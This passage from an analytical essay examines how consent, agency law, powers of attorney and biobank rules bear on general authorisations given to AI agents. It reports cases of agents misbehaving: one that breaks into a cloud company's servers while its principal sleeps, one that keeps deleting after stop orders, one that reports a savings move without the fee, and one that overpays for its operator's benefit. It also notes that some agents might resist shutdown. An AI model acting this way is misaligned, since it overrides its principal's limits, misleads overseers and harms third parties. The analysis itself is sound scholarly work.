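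Chwang also considers a seducer who ignores refusals because his partners always consent afterwards. He suggests that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal usually outweighs consent that the same person gives at another time. Other areas probably need such rules too. If Ana has told her agent not to touch her savings, the agent's confidence that she will thank it next month is a poor reason to move them.

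In any case, approval on Tuesday can't guide an agent on Monday. All it has on Monday is a prediction.

### Predicting the answer

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, measured how good such predictions can be. They recruited 205 people in the United States and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share particular data with tools for purposes such as banking, travel and music. They could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also wanted data that the task didn't need.

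Wu and colleagues then built a system to predict the answers. They gave a language model each person's earlier decisions and details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. A second program looked for participants with similar answers and passed its most confident recommendations to the language model. The combined system was right 85.1% of the time.

People had allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions, so a program that always guessed "allow" would have scored about 69%, but it would also have shared everything people wanted to withhold. The system scored 66.9% without any of a person's own past decisions and 77.7% with their decisions on one to four earlier tasks.

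In 1,000 requests with the same mix of answers, the full system would share data against the person's wishes about 47 times and withhold data they were willing to share about 103 times. Its accuracy rose to 94.4% if it answered only when it was most confident, but people then had to decide about three-quarters of the requests themselves. The system was right every time for about one participant in eight, but only 49% of the time for one person whose choices varied a lot from one area of life to another.

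A system that learns from people's choices will learn their mistakes too, and even a perfect prediction would repeat those mistakes. When participants wrongly thought a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time.

The test also left out the most relevant answers. Wu and colleagues used only "always" and "never" as the correct answers to predict. But when a task needed the data, participants chose one of those only about 45% of the time on average. The other 55% of the time, they picked an answer that included "ask me next time". Software might well guess what they would say next time, but they had said they wanted to be asked.

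Even a very accurate prediction is evidence about consent, not consent itself. Saunders imagines a country where 99% of people have signed up as organ donors, and a surgeon who removes a dead patient's organs without checking the register. The patient had very probably signed up, but the surgeon still acted wrongly. Enoch mentions the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you were certain he would say yes, you wouldn't have permission to take it. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, asks whether a robot that infers a person's goals and acts on them unasked has that person's implicit consent. If implicit consent is something the person gives, the robot doesn't have it.

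A person's past choices are still useful evidence for interpreting a permission she has given. If Ana tells her agent to book a flight to Morocco, her past choices help to show whether she meant the agent to give the airline her passport number. On Dougherty's account of scope, this kind of evidence settles what her consent covers. If she has said nothing about travel, her past choices show only what she would probably say if asked.

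Ana can also authorise her agent to act on its predictions of her choices by telling it, "decide the way I would about music and calendar data, and ask me about everything else". She has then actually consented to a procedure, and she can judge whether that was sensible by how accurate the agent's predictions are. Wu and colleagues propose something similar, a design in which users keep control over whether to accept the system's decisions. People may come to expect an agent to act on a good guess in small matters, such as muting a phone during a concert. It would take much more evidence to show that they expect this for passports.

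### The class at midnight

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents*, a discussion paper published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in May 2026, is based on meetings of a working group of lawyers, academics and people from industry. It includes a case, labelled hypothetical, in which an AI agent reasons about its principal's absence. A reader could miss that the case is hypothetical in The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, which retells it and adds that "real people lost real money".

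Alice has given her personal assistant agent access to an online document with her contact and card details. With each new task, she tells it to ask before it does anything sensitive or high-impact. One day she tells it to sign her up for a popular class that opens for booking at midnight, but at midnight the document is unavailable because the cloud company that stores it is doing maintenance. The agent breaks into the company's servers to get the details. In its recorded reasoning, it classed this as a high-impact act and noted that it would normally have consulted her, but concluded that she was asleep and that the class might soon be full.

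Alice's silence can't count as tacit consent, because she was asleep, like Hume's passenger, and nobody had asked her anything. Normative consent doesn't apply either, because refusing a break-in would hardly have been wrong.

Hypothetical consent looks more promising because Alice clearly wanted a place in the class, but that is very weak evidence that she would agree to a break-in to get one. Even if the agent knew she would agree, she had told it that decisions like this were hers. This made the decision a matter of sovereignty, and Enoch thinks hypothetical consent is no substitute for actual consent in such matters.

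The agent reasoned much like the emergency doctor. Neither could ask, and each expected the person to lose something she wanted if they waited. But Alice risked missing a class, not dying, and unlike the patient, she had given an instruction to ask first. If the agent could set that instruction aside because she was asleep, it would fail just when she couldn't watch what the agent was doing.

The case would be harder to judge if the details had been available but the booking site had added a non-refundable $5 fee. If Alice had never told the agent to ask, her request and her past bookings might be good evidence that she had already permitted a fee that small. But she told it to check with her about things such as purchases, and the fee wasn't part of what she had asked for, so the agent should probably leave her a message and risk losing the place.

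Alice might approve in the morning. If the agent tells her only that she has a place, her approval doesn't cover the break-in. If she hears the whole story and honestly doesn't mind, on Chwang's view she gives up her own complaint that the agent ignored her instruction. The cloud company still has its complaint, which she can't waive.

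## How the law reads general grants of authority

Philosophers mainly ask what Ana's yes makes permissible between her and Ben. Courts also have to decide whether a stranger who dealt with Ben can hold Ana to the deal. The standard summary of how US courts decide this is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It isn't a statute, but judges often follow it.

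### What Ben could reasonably believe

Ana goes abroad for a month and asks Ben to sell her car. His express authority covers what she tells him to do. He also has implied authority to do things she never mentioned but that the sale requires, such as advertising the car and letting buyers test-drive it. The Restatement extends a representative's authority to acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as quoted in Open Casebook, a free collection of teaching materials for law students. The same page gives the example of someone who has agreed to repair a car's brakes. She can use a half-inch socket without separate permission, but the job doesn't entitle her to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology.

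Express and implied authority together make up actual authority. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), Ben has actual authority for an act if and only if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what Ana has said or done that she wishes him to do it.

This test works well for unforeseeable acts because it depends on what Ben can reasonably believe when he acts, not on whether Ana had the act in mind when she gave her instructions. By then he may know a good deal that she didn't. If Ben had been chasing Ana's invoices, he would have had no authority to send the reminder that arrived on the morning of the funeral, because he would have read the client's email the day before. But he can't act on a prediction of her wishes alone. Even if he is certain that she would like her flat painted while she is away, he has no authority to hire a painter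 if she has said nothing about the flat.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives an example of how much room the test leaves. At three in the afternoon, a manager hands an assistant a document that has to reach an office about 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The manager says it's urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant chooses FedEx, which charges $150 for overnight delivery, although UPS charges $100 and the US Postal Service $75.

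Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend twice the price of the cheapest service. The manager had stressed the deadline and said nothing about price, and people commonly use FedEx. A reasonable person who knew what the assistant knew could therefore believe that the manager accepted the cost. The manager has to reimburse the full $150, even if she would have picked the cheapest service herself.

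If the manager had complained about courier bills the week before, and all three services guaranteed delivery by eight, the assistant would struggle to show that choosing FedEx was reasonable. Hiring a private driver for $600 would be even harder to defend. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) discusses a version in which the principal sets a $100 limit. A representative who spends $150 anyway may have to pay the extra $50 himself.

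Another of the Restatement's examples, which Open Casebook turns into an exercise, closely resembles Robb's case. Pat, a photographer, authorises her business manager, Anne, to endorse and deposit cheques from publishers. Anne understands that she may not make other agreements for Pat. Under a line printed on the back of one cheque, endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. Anne endorses it. She has authority to endorse the cheque, but no actual authority to give up Pat's claims, because she doesn't believe she can. Robb had allowed Muse to reply to the buyer, but he says he hadn't allowed the acceptance in that reply. A court could likewise treat the two separately.

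But a buyer can't see what has passed between a principal and a representative, so the law also recognises apparent authority. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), actual authority depends on what the representative reasonably believes, and apparent authority on what the third party reasonably believes. In both cases the belief must be traceable to the principal. Suppose Ana tells a buyer that Ben is handling the sale, but privately tells Ben to take no less than €5,000. If Ben agrees to €4,500, the buyer can hold Ana to that price, and Ana can then claim against Ben for ignoring her limit. Desai and Riedl point out that without apparent authority, principals could keep the profitable contracts and disown the rest, and nobody would deal with a representative on those terms.

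Robb's buyer could probably rely on a simpler argument, because the messages came from Robb's own account and gave the buyer no reason to think anyone else was writing. The result would be much the same, and Robb might have to sell the keyboard for CA$10 even if he is right that he never authorised the sale.

### General words and reserved acts

Suppose Ana signs a power of attorney that appoints Ben to manage her affairs and lets him do anything she could do herself. Read literally, it would allow him to give her flat to his sister.

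Section 201 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many American states have adopted, limits what a general grant of authority covers. The Utah Legislature's *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024) allows a representative to do certain things only if the document expressly says so. These include making a gift, changing who will receive a payment such as life insurance when the principal dies, creating or changing a trust, and delegating his authority to someone else. General words such as "all acts that a principal could do" are not enough. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) contains the same list but also allows a court order to supply the authority. Section 201 limits express powers too. In the Texas version, reprinted in Public.Law's *Tex. Est. Code Section 751.031*, a representative who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant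 can't use an express power over gifts to benefit himself unless the document also allows that.

The introduction to the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), written by NCCUSL, the national conference that writes model laws for the states, explains the reason for the list. Banks and others had often refused to accept powers of attorney, so the Act penalises unjustified refusals and doesn't require anyone to investigate the representative. This makes abuse easier, so the Act also requires express words for acts that could drain the principal's property or change who inherits it. The drafters had also surveyed specialists in wills, trusts and the law of old age, and over 70% of the 371 who replied wanted gifts to require express authority. The survey is good evidence of what practitioners thought wise, but it doesn't show what ordinary principals expect when they sign.

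French law has had a broader rule since 1804. Under the original text of article 1988 of the Civil Code, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), a mandate in general terms "embraces only acts of administration", as translated in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1988 of the French Civil Code*. A representative needs an express mandate to sell or mortgage the principal's property. Under article 1989, also reproduced by Criminocorpus, he may do nothing beyond his mandate, and power to settle a dispute doesn't include power to send it to arbitration. A newer provision applies the same approach to representatives in general. According to Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code*, general words cover acts that preserve or administer property, while a specific power covers the acts it names and anything incidental to them.

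Under the American uniform act, a general power over Ana's property lets Ben sell her flat for her benefit, but he can't give away her bicycle. Under France's article 1988, he can collect the rent and have the roof repaired, but he can't sell the flat. The American list mainly protects Ana from losing something for nothing or having her estate plan changed, while the French rule also protects her from a fair sale that she didn't want.

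France relaxes its rule for mandates that people make in case they later become unable to look after themselves. Petroff Law Firm's *Article 490 of the French Civil Code* shows that general words in such a mandate can cover sales too, presumably because the principal may no longer be able to give more specific authority by the time it is needed. Gifts still need a judge's permission.

Neither rule requires Ana to foresee what Ben will do, because legislators have already decided which acts a general authorisation should not cover. If Ana told an AI agent to "act for me online", the French approach would let it deal with her utility bills but not sell her camera. That approach would be less useful for acts that matter for reasons other than property, such as creating Luo's dating profile.

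For everyday instructions, American common law has no such list. Desai and Riedl note that a principal who gives a representative wide discretion must accept his reasonable use of it, even if she later regrets it. The law is much stricter when a representative wants permission to act against the principal's interests. For example, Ana can let Ben buy the car himself or take a commission from the buyer. But under the American Law Institute's rule, he must deal with her fairly and disclose the material facts, unless she already knows them or doesn't want to know them. Her consent must also cover either that particular deal or a specified type of deal that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course, so she can't give general consent in advance to kinds of disloyalty she has no reason to expect.

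### How authority ends

Ana can revoke Ben's authority at any time, even if she promised not to, though she may owe him damages for breaking the promise. This matches the moral view that a later refusal overrides earlier consent. The main exception is a power that exists to protect someone other than the person who grants it. If Ana borrows €3,000 from Ben and gives him the power to sell her car if she doesn't repay him, she can't cancel that power on the day the debt falls due.

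Ben's authority also ends if Ana dies, or if circumstances change so much that he should realise she would no longer want him to act. The rule about changed circumstances fits the AI agent that kept booking flat viewings after Ana had signed a lease. A human assistant who had seen the lease would have lost his authority on 3 March, even if Ana had not told him to stop.

Ana's revocation or death ends Ben's authority only when he has notice of it. If she revokes his authority by letter and he sells the car before the letter arrives, he had authority to sell. Even after he reads it, he may keep his apparent authority while buyers can reasonably believe he acts for her, so Ana should tell them too. The notice rule works because a person who learns he has lost his authority can stop. A human representative would have lost his authority on reading the first of Summer Yue's two orders to stop.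 Both orders reached her AI agent, but the deletions continued.

Traditionally, a representative's authority ended when the principal lost capacity, just when the principal most needed help. A durable power of attorney survives that loss. The uniform act makes every power durable unless the document says otherwise, because its drafters thought most people would prefer this to having a court appoint a guardian. If Ana had signed a durable power before her stroke, Ben could have kept paying her rent.

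The act also ends authority in some situations that people may not think to write down. If Ana appoints her husband, his authority normally stops when either of them files for divorce. A similar rule would have helped Antonio with the boyfriend he had told to come in whenever he liked.

A principal can also arrange for a power to begin only if she becomes incapacitated. The act lets her name the person who will decide whether that has happened, and otherwise leaves the decision to a doctor or psychologist. This seems much safer than Bucci and colleagues' proposal to have software infer her condition from her recent behaviour. Since an incapacitated principal can't supervise anyone, the act also lists people who may ask a court to review what the representative has done. If an AI agent is to keep working through its principal's illness, someone must be able to ask for such a review of its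 actions too.

### Passing the job on

Ana chose Ben, so he can't normally hand the sale to his cousin. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes two exceptions. Ben may appoint a helper, or subagent, if he reasonably believes, from something Ana has said or done, that she consents. He may also appoint one in an emergency or other unforeseen situation if he can't reach her and has to act to protect her interests.

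If the cousin takes over, he owes duties to both Ana and Ben, and Ben remains responsible to Ana for what his cousin does. Section 201 is stricter, because a representative under a power of attorney can delegate his authority only if the document expressly allows it.

An AI agent can start copies of itself or pass work to another company's agent in seconds. Kolt asks whether it should also be able to hire people, and whether a helper should report only to the AI agent that appointed it or to the human principal as well. For human helpers, the law has largely answered the second question, since the cousin is Ana's representative too. But much of the protection comes from the rule that makes Ben answer for his cousin. If an AI agent does the appointing, that rule doesn't identify anyone who can pay. (Software can also limit how far permissions travel, but a technical limit doesn't compensate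 anybody when it fails.)

### Adopting an act afterwards

Suppose Ben also sells Ana's bicycle, which she never asked him to do. If she approves when she comes home, she ratifies the sale, which means the law treats it as authorised from the start. She can ratify it by saying so, or by conduct that implies consent, such as knowingly keeping the money. Ratification goes further than Chwang's idea that someone who doesn't mind gives up her complaint, because it also creates a contract between Ana and the buyer that either can enforce.

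The Restatement sets several conditions because this power to approve a sale retroactively could be unfair to other people. Ben must have acted, or claimed to act, on Ana's behalf. She has to accept the whole transaction, so she can't keep the price and refuse to hand over the lock that Ben included in the deal. She must also act in time, so she can't force the sale on the buyer if he has already withdrawn or the bicycle has been wrecked in the meantime.

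Ratification also doesn't bind someone who was unaware of material facts and didn't realise she was missing anything. Ana's AI agent moved her savings and reported only the better rate, and she said "great" without knowing about the fee for closing the old account. If a human representative had done this, and the fee had been large enough to matter, her "great" would not have bound her.

The rule protects someone less if she knows that she hasn't looked. Suppose Ana's AI agent gives her a list of forty completed actions with a button marked "Approve all", and she presses it without opening the list. If a human representative had given her the list, a court could find that she had accepted the risk of what was in it. The law here draws Keren and Lev's distinction between error and acknowledged ignorance. Developers have a reason to put any unusual action at the top of the list and describe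 it in full, since approval of a bare total shows very little about what the user wanted.

A principal who knowingly ratifies a wrongful act that her representative committed on her behalf can become liable to the victim. If a human assistant had broken into the cloud company's servers to get Alice a place in her class, and she knew this when she told him the next morning that she was happy with everything he had done, she could become liable to the company.

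### One signature and the unread terms

People also give general consent when they sign a contract they haven't read. The best-known account of what they agree to is in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) by Karl Llewellyn, an American legal scholar and the chief drafter of the Uniform Commercial Code. Llewellyn thought that a customer specifically agrees to the broad type of transaction and the few terms the parties have discussed, such as the price. She gives only blanket assent to the seller's other terms, provided they are "not unreasonable or indecent" and don't undermine what the parties discussed.

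Suppose Ana pays for an AI agent to manage her email and signs the company's terms without reading them. On Llewellyn's theory, she is bound by an ordinary clause about how much notice she must give to cancel, but not by one that lets the company sell her emails, because that clause is unreasonable and defeats the purpose of the deal.

The theory could also be applied to the agent's acts. Ana's instruction would play the part of the discussed terms, and her standing authorisation would cover anything else the agent did that was reasonable and consistent with the instruction. This gives believable results for her inbox, since it would cover newsletters she had never seen but not the unread legal notice. However, nobody can examine the agent's future acts when she authorises them. The unread terms already exist when she signs, so a consumer group or a regulator can read them and object before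 they harm her.

Critics of blanket assent mainly object that it isn't assent. A customer who hasn't read a form hasn't agreed to any of its clauses, fair or unfair, so a clause's fairness, rather than the customer's agreement, seems to make it binding. Margaret Jane Radin argues along these lines in *Boilerplate* (2013), which describes how legal thinking lets consent degrade by stages into mere notice. The contract scholar Randy Barnett had earlier defended a view close to Llewellyn's with the example of someone who promises to do whatever a friend has written in a sealed envelope. That person does knowingly agree to something unknown, within limits.

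Barnett's example fits people who realise they are accepting an envelope better than it fits someone who thinks she is only pressing a button to continue. Even so, this criticism weakens the case for calling her acceptance consent more than it weakens the case for the rule. A court may be right to enforce an ordinary cancellation clause because the clause is fair and customers rely on cheap standard contracts, but it shouldn't then cite the customer's consent as the reason.

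A representative can also bind someone to terms that person has never read. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a dispute over terms printed on packages of roof shingles. The homeowners never saw the packages because their roofers had ordered and opened them. The court held that the roofers' authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the terms, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration. If courts took the same view of AI agents, a person who told one to buy a kettle could lose the right to sue the seller when the agent accepted the seller's terms.

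### A representative that owes nothing

Strictly speaking, none of these rules applies to an AI agent as it would to Ben. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook that a machine or computer program can't be a legal agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. Kolt notes that the Restatement requires a representative to be a person or an organisation with legal capacity. An agency relationship also requires both sides to agree to it, and Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that current AI agents can't do so.

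A company can't easily avoid liability by claiming that its AI system is responsible instead. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. According to Desai and Riedl, the airline then suggested to a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument.

If an AI agent is only a tool, a court may treat its acts as the user's own. This is simple for the people she deals with but could leave her worse off than agency law would. The rules that limited Ben assume that he has authority he can exceed, and a tool has none. If Ben spends $150 after Ana has set a limit of $100, he may owe her the extra $50. An AI agent that overspends in the same way can't owe her anything, so she loses the $50 unless the seller or the company that runs the agent refunds it.

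Kolt doubts that the usual ways of controlling representatives will work on AI agents. Pay and penalties influence people because people care about money. A developer could make an AI agent care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Supervision is difficult when an agent works faster than anyone can follow, and using other AI systems as supervisors adds more software that can fail. Shutting down an agent that a business depends on may be costly, and some agents might resist. In Kolt's view, many failures also come from incompetence, which better incentives wouldn't fix.

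Desai and Riedl agree that courts shouldn't simply treat software as a human representative, but they are more optimistic about controlling it. They use agency law to list the harms to avoid and look to engineering to prevent much of that harm. An AI agent can't buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the order. It usually reaches that system through an API, a defined set of requests that one program accepts from another. Marketplaces and card companies already protect buyers from many bad transactions. Desai and Riedl add that a developer can make software report to its user with "little room to disobey", while a human representative can easily keep quiet.

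The incidents of 2026 support Kolt's doubts about prevention. The agent that wiped PocketOS's database did so with one request, which the cloud provider's system accepted. An interface blocks only the requests its designers chose to block. Yue's agent had been clearly told to wait but lost the instruction. Desai and Riedl have a better case on record-keeping, since a log can establish what an AI agent did far more reliably than Ben's memory of a phone call, and Kolt accepts this advantage. But a log mostly helps after the damage, when someone has to decide who should pay for it.

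Both sides want AI agents to be loyal to their users, but loyalty is harder to check than whether an agent stays within a budget. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a user asks for an item that costs less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450, and pays the higher price because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and she may never learn of the cheaper offer. A human representative who did this would break the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai propose that developers train AI agents to meet that duty, but the company that trains the agent also profits from the deal.

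One solution would be to treat the company as the user's representative and the software as the company's instrument. The company, which has assets and a reputation to lose, would then owe the duties. Ana could claim her $50, and a vague line about "partners" in the terms of service would hardly count as disclosure of the material facts. But a representative has to agree to act for the principal, and companies can write terms that deny they have agreed to this. According to Gabison and Xian, providers may resist liability because they can't anticipate how people will use their agents. Providers and users could divide the risk by contract, but Gabison and Xian think that legislators and courts first have to settle who is liable when the contract doesn't cover the question. They add that a user who carelessly chose an unsuitable AI agent, or failed to supervise it, could be liable for the harm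 it did to a third party.

Even a clear rule about liability would require evidence of who had authorised what. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical systems can show that an AI agent had permission to use a resource, but not under what legal authority it acted or who is responsible for it. They propose a public register that ties each AI agent to a legal person, with software that checks the agent's acts against legal terms as it acts. This would at least give an injured buyer someone to sue, but Ana and the company could still disagree about what her general instruction meant. Blycha and colleagues list testing the design in practice among their open questions.

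## Consent to unknown future uses in medical research and data law

Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for research, have to interpret a donor's general consent whenever a scientist proposes a new study, whereas courts usually interpret a general instruction after a dispute has begun. Most medical research used to be done on a person's body, so a doctor could describe the procedure and its risks beforehand. Genetics changed this, according to *Open consent, biobanking and data protection law*, because a laboratory can work on a sample without the donor. A donor gives blood once, and researchers may still be using it decades later.

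UK Biobank set out to recruit 500,000 people aged 40 to 69 and to follow their health for as long as they take part. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) reports that biobanks failed to anticipate the value of sequencing the whole genome of every sample, or that drug companies would invest in collections that began with public money. Asking every donor for consent again before each study would be slow and expensive. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) adds that many donors drop out at that point because researchers can't find them.

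### Six ways to ask a donor

Ethicists have proposed several kinds of consent for such collections. These kinds of consent differ in how much the donor decides at the start and in who decides about each later study.

| Consent | What the donor agrees to | What happens when someone proposes a new study |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | One study, described in advance | Researchers ask her again |
| Tiered | As much as she picks from a menu, such as cancer research only | It can use her sample if it fits her choices |
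| Broad | Future studies within stated limits | A committee usually checks it against those limits |
| Blanket | Any future research | It can use her sample without a new request |
| Dynamic | Whatever she sets on an online platform | The platform applies her current settings or asks her |
| Meta | Which requests she wants, for each type of data or research | She gets a request only where she chose to |

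Specific consent is the traditional standard. Wiertz and Boldt (2022), in *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, describe tiered consent as a compromise between specific and broad consent. (Usage varies, and some writers use "blanket" and "broad" for the same thing.)

Kaye and colleagues are the main proponents of dynamic consent. A donor logs in to a website or app, where she can agree to a new study, change an earlier choice or pause messages. The software attaches her choices to any of her data sent to laboratories. She can refuse one kind of research and stay in the biobank, whereas many biobanks make donors either accept all the research they approve or leave.

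Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed meta-consent partly because they worried that people who get too many consent requests might start answering without thinking, and that their answers would then stop protecting them. Under their proposal, people first decide which requests they want to receive. Someone might want a request before every commercial study, for example, but let public researchers use her records without asking. In *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (2017), they also propose regularly reminding people to review their choices.

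### Whether broad consent can be informed

Critics of broad consent argue that nobody can inform a donor about a study that doesn't exist yet. One interviewee in *Ethical issues in the export, storage and reuse of human biological samples*, a study in Ghana and Kenya, called such consent invalid and asked, "How can that be consenting to something that I don't know".

Mark Sheehan took up this objection in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011). In their later article, Sheehan and colleagues call it a fallacy to think that only specific consent can be fully informed. If Ana asks a friend to order for her at a restaurant, she needs to know how he will choose, and perhaps whether he remembers that she hates fish, but not which dish he will pick. A donor likewise needs to know what the research is for, who will select the studies and what standards they will apply. They call this consent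 to governance. They also compare it to marriage, which commits people to an uncertain future, though the history of English marriage law shows how badly others can misread an open-ended commitment.

If donors are consenting to how research will be governed, that governance has to exist. *Patients' decision to contribute to a biobank* gives the usual rationale for broad consent, which is that people can make a reasonably informed decision if they have relevant general information and an ethics committee approves every later project. *Lessons from HeLa Cells* reports that most participants in an expert workshop at the US National Institutes of Health endorsed broad consent with oversight. It criticises an American proposal that would have kept broad consent but dropped ethics review.

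The committee and the stated purpose protect donors in different ways. A committee can turn down a study that is dangerous, badly designed or outside what donors agreed to, but it can't know that a particular donor objects to a safe study. Wiertz and Boldt discuss an argument by Mikkelsen and colleagues that the main risk to donors is a leak of information, which depends much more on the biobank's security than on the study. If so, donors don't need to hear about each study. Wiertz and Boldt answer that self-determination also includes deciding which research to support. Someone who opposes abortion may not want her blood to help make abortions safer, even if nobody ever finds out. A biobank whose stated purpose is heart disease research would give her little to worry about, but one for women's health might concern her.

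Meta-consent, which lets donors choose which kinds of research to allow in advance and which to be asked about, solves only part of the problem. *Ethical Issues in Consent for the Reuse of Data* reports Neil Manson's criticism that it leaves future uses as unknowable as before. Suppose a donor allows all public research but wants a request before any commercial study. If a drug company puts money into a publicly funded biobank, it is unclear which of her two answers applies.

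### Who decides how much choice to offer

Even if broad and specific consent are both valid, someone has to decide which one a donor can give. Sheehan and colleagues ask why the donor should make that decision. A customer in a sandwich shop picks the fillings because it is her lunch. An airline passenger can decide whether to fly, but can't change the destination once the plane is taxiing. A volunteer on an overseas aid programme can't normally leave or switch countries at will, because the people the programme helps rely on her.

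They think research is most like the aid programme. If donors keep changing their terms, the results and future patients may suffer. Researchers and the bodies that govern them should therefore design the offer, and donors should accept or decline it. Donors could still withdraw, on terms the biobank had set out beforehand.

The argument gives researchers good reason to offer only broad consent if they have to choose, but it doesn't show that offering more choice would usually harm research. A biobank loses less when a donor refuses only commercial studies than when she leaves because she couldn't refuse them separately. Whether more choice would harm research overall depends on how many people would use the extra choices and what they would choose.

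### What donors choose

In May 2016 Ploug and Holm invited 1,000 Danish adults to try an app for meta-consent. Of these, 188 had no suitable phone or tablet, 407 declined, and 221 eventually completed it. Each chose a setting for four types of data and five types of research, including these three:

| Type of research | Never allow | Always ask | Ask rarely | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
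| Private, non-commercial | 1.8% | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Private, commercial | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

Hardly anyone refused outright, but 137 of the 221 people wanted to be asked before every commercial study and only 66 before every public one. At least 71 people therefore gave different answers for the two, and a single setting for both would have misrepresented them.

About 77% found the choices easy or very easy to understand, and 89% thought it important to offer people such choices. However, Ploug and Holm didn't test whether users had understood the choices, and half of the users spent 30 seconds or less on the page about types of research. The people who finished were also somewhat better educated than the average Dane and probably more comfortable with technology.

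Surveys elsewhere suggest that no single policy would please everyone. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* reports how a representative sample of Americans judged five policies. Broad consent and study-by-study consent were each unacceptable to a substantial minority, even though the second should appeal most to people who dislike the first. In *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, a study in Malawi and South Africa, participants preferred broad consent to specific consent.

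Researchers may accept unlimited use more readily than donors do. *Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* reports interviews with 30 biomedical researchers in Nigeria, of whom 12 accepted blanket consent and nine preferred broad consent. One interviewee said that most people forget about a sample once they have given it. If so, this is also a problem for dynamic consent, because donors have to remember the platform to change their choices on it. Teare, Prictor and Kaye (2020), in *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research*, look back on twelve years of trials of such platforms. The Danish trial recorded only people's first choices, so we can't tell from it how many would have come back to revise them.

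### Consent in European and American rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People can withdraw it at any time. An organisation can sometimes use personal data on another legal basis, such as the public interest or its own legitimate interests. But if it relies on consent, it has to say what the data is for, which is hard for a biobank.

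Recital 33, one of the explanatory passages that introduce the GDPR, addresses this by letting people consent to certain areas of scientific research when researchers can't yet fully specify the purpose. Wiertz and Boldt report that scholars disagree about whether traditional broad consent meets the GDPR's standard. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which tries to ensure that regulators apply the law consistently, took a position in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The draft accepts broad consent if it names an area such as cancer research, or an expected result such as better treatments, but treats "scientific research" alone as too vague. The consultation on the draft closed on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board closes consultation on guidelines* (2026).

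Under the draft, a research team has to check whether a new project falls within the area the donor agreed to and whether it matches what she could reasonably expect. If it fails either test, the team should ask her again. A project that passes both may still take a direction that nobody expected. These tests are close to Dougherty's account of scope and to the agency rule about what a representative can reasonably believe, except that the team has to apply them in advance and may have to defend its answer to a regulator.

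The EDPB also wants safeguards to make up for the vague purpose. It says researchers should publish details of each project, so that donors can decide whether to withdraw, and should consider an independent oversight body and a time limit on the consent. In one of its examples, a network of hospitals collects patients' data for research for five years. After that, it collects nothing new from a patient unless she agrees again at her next visit. It can keep using the data it already has for a further specified period. If the network adds a branch of medicine that the original consent didn't cover, it asks for her consent to that too.

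If she withdraws, the researchers must stop using her data and then delete or anonymise it, unless they have another legal basis for keeping it. Their earlier work remains lawful, much as a sale Ben made before Ana revoked his authority remains valid.

American rules are looser about how long consent can last. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that the Common Rule, which governs federally supported research on people, has allowed researchers to use broad consent since January 2019. Before that, researchers had to get consent for each study or ask a review board to waive it. The new option covers only the storage, maintenance and later research use of identifiable information and samples. Researchers must tell donors how long the permission lasts, but the period can be indefinite.

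Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open-Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, show what open-ended consent can mean for a healthy 25-year-old who gives a blood sample and lets researchers see her future health records. Years later those records may include a mental illness, an addiction or violence at home. She can still withdraw, but she probably won't remember that she agreed. Rothstein and colleagues propose limiting access to future records to a set period, such as five years, after which researchers would have to ask again. Some donors would be impossible to find by then, but the researchers could keep using the samples and records they already had.

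Researchers won't necessarily use broad consent just because it is legal. Rothstein and colleagues point out that American researchers can remove identifying details from samples and records and then use them without telling anyone, which gives them a reason to skip broad consent. A donor's control over her sample may therefore depend less on what she signed than on whether the laboratory chooses to keep her identifying details.

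### What regulators have written about AI agents

In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agentic AI, its term for systems built from AI agents. In the chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO warns that organisations may define their purposes too broadly to cover everything an agent might do. It wants a specific purpose for each stage of an agent's development and use, and it rejects giving an agent information just because the information might be useful one day.

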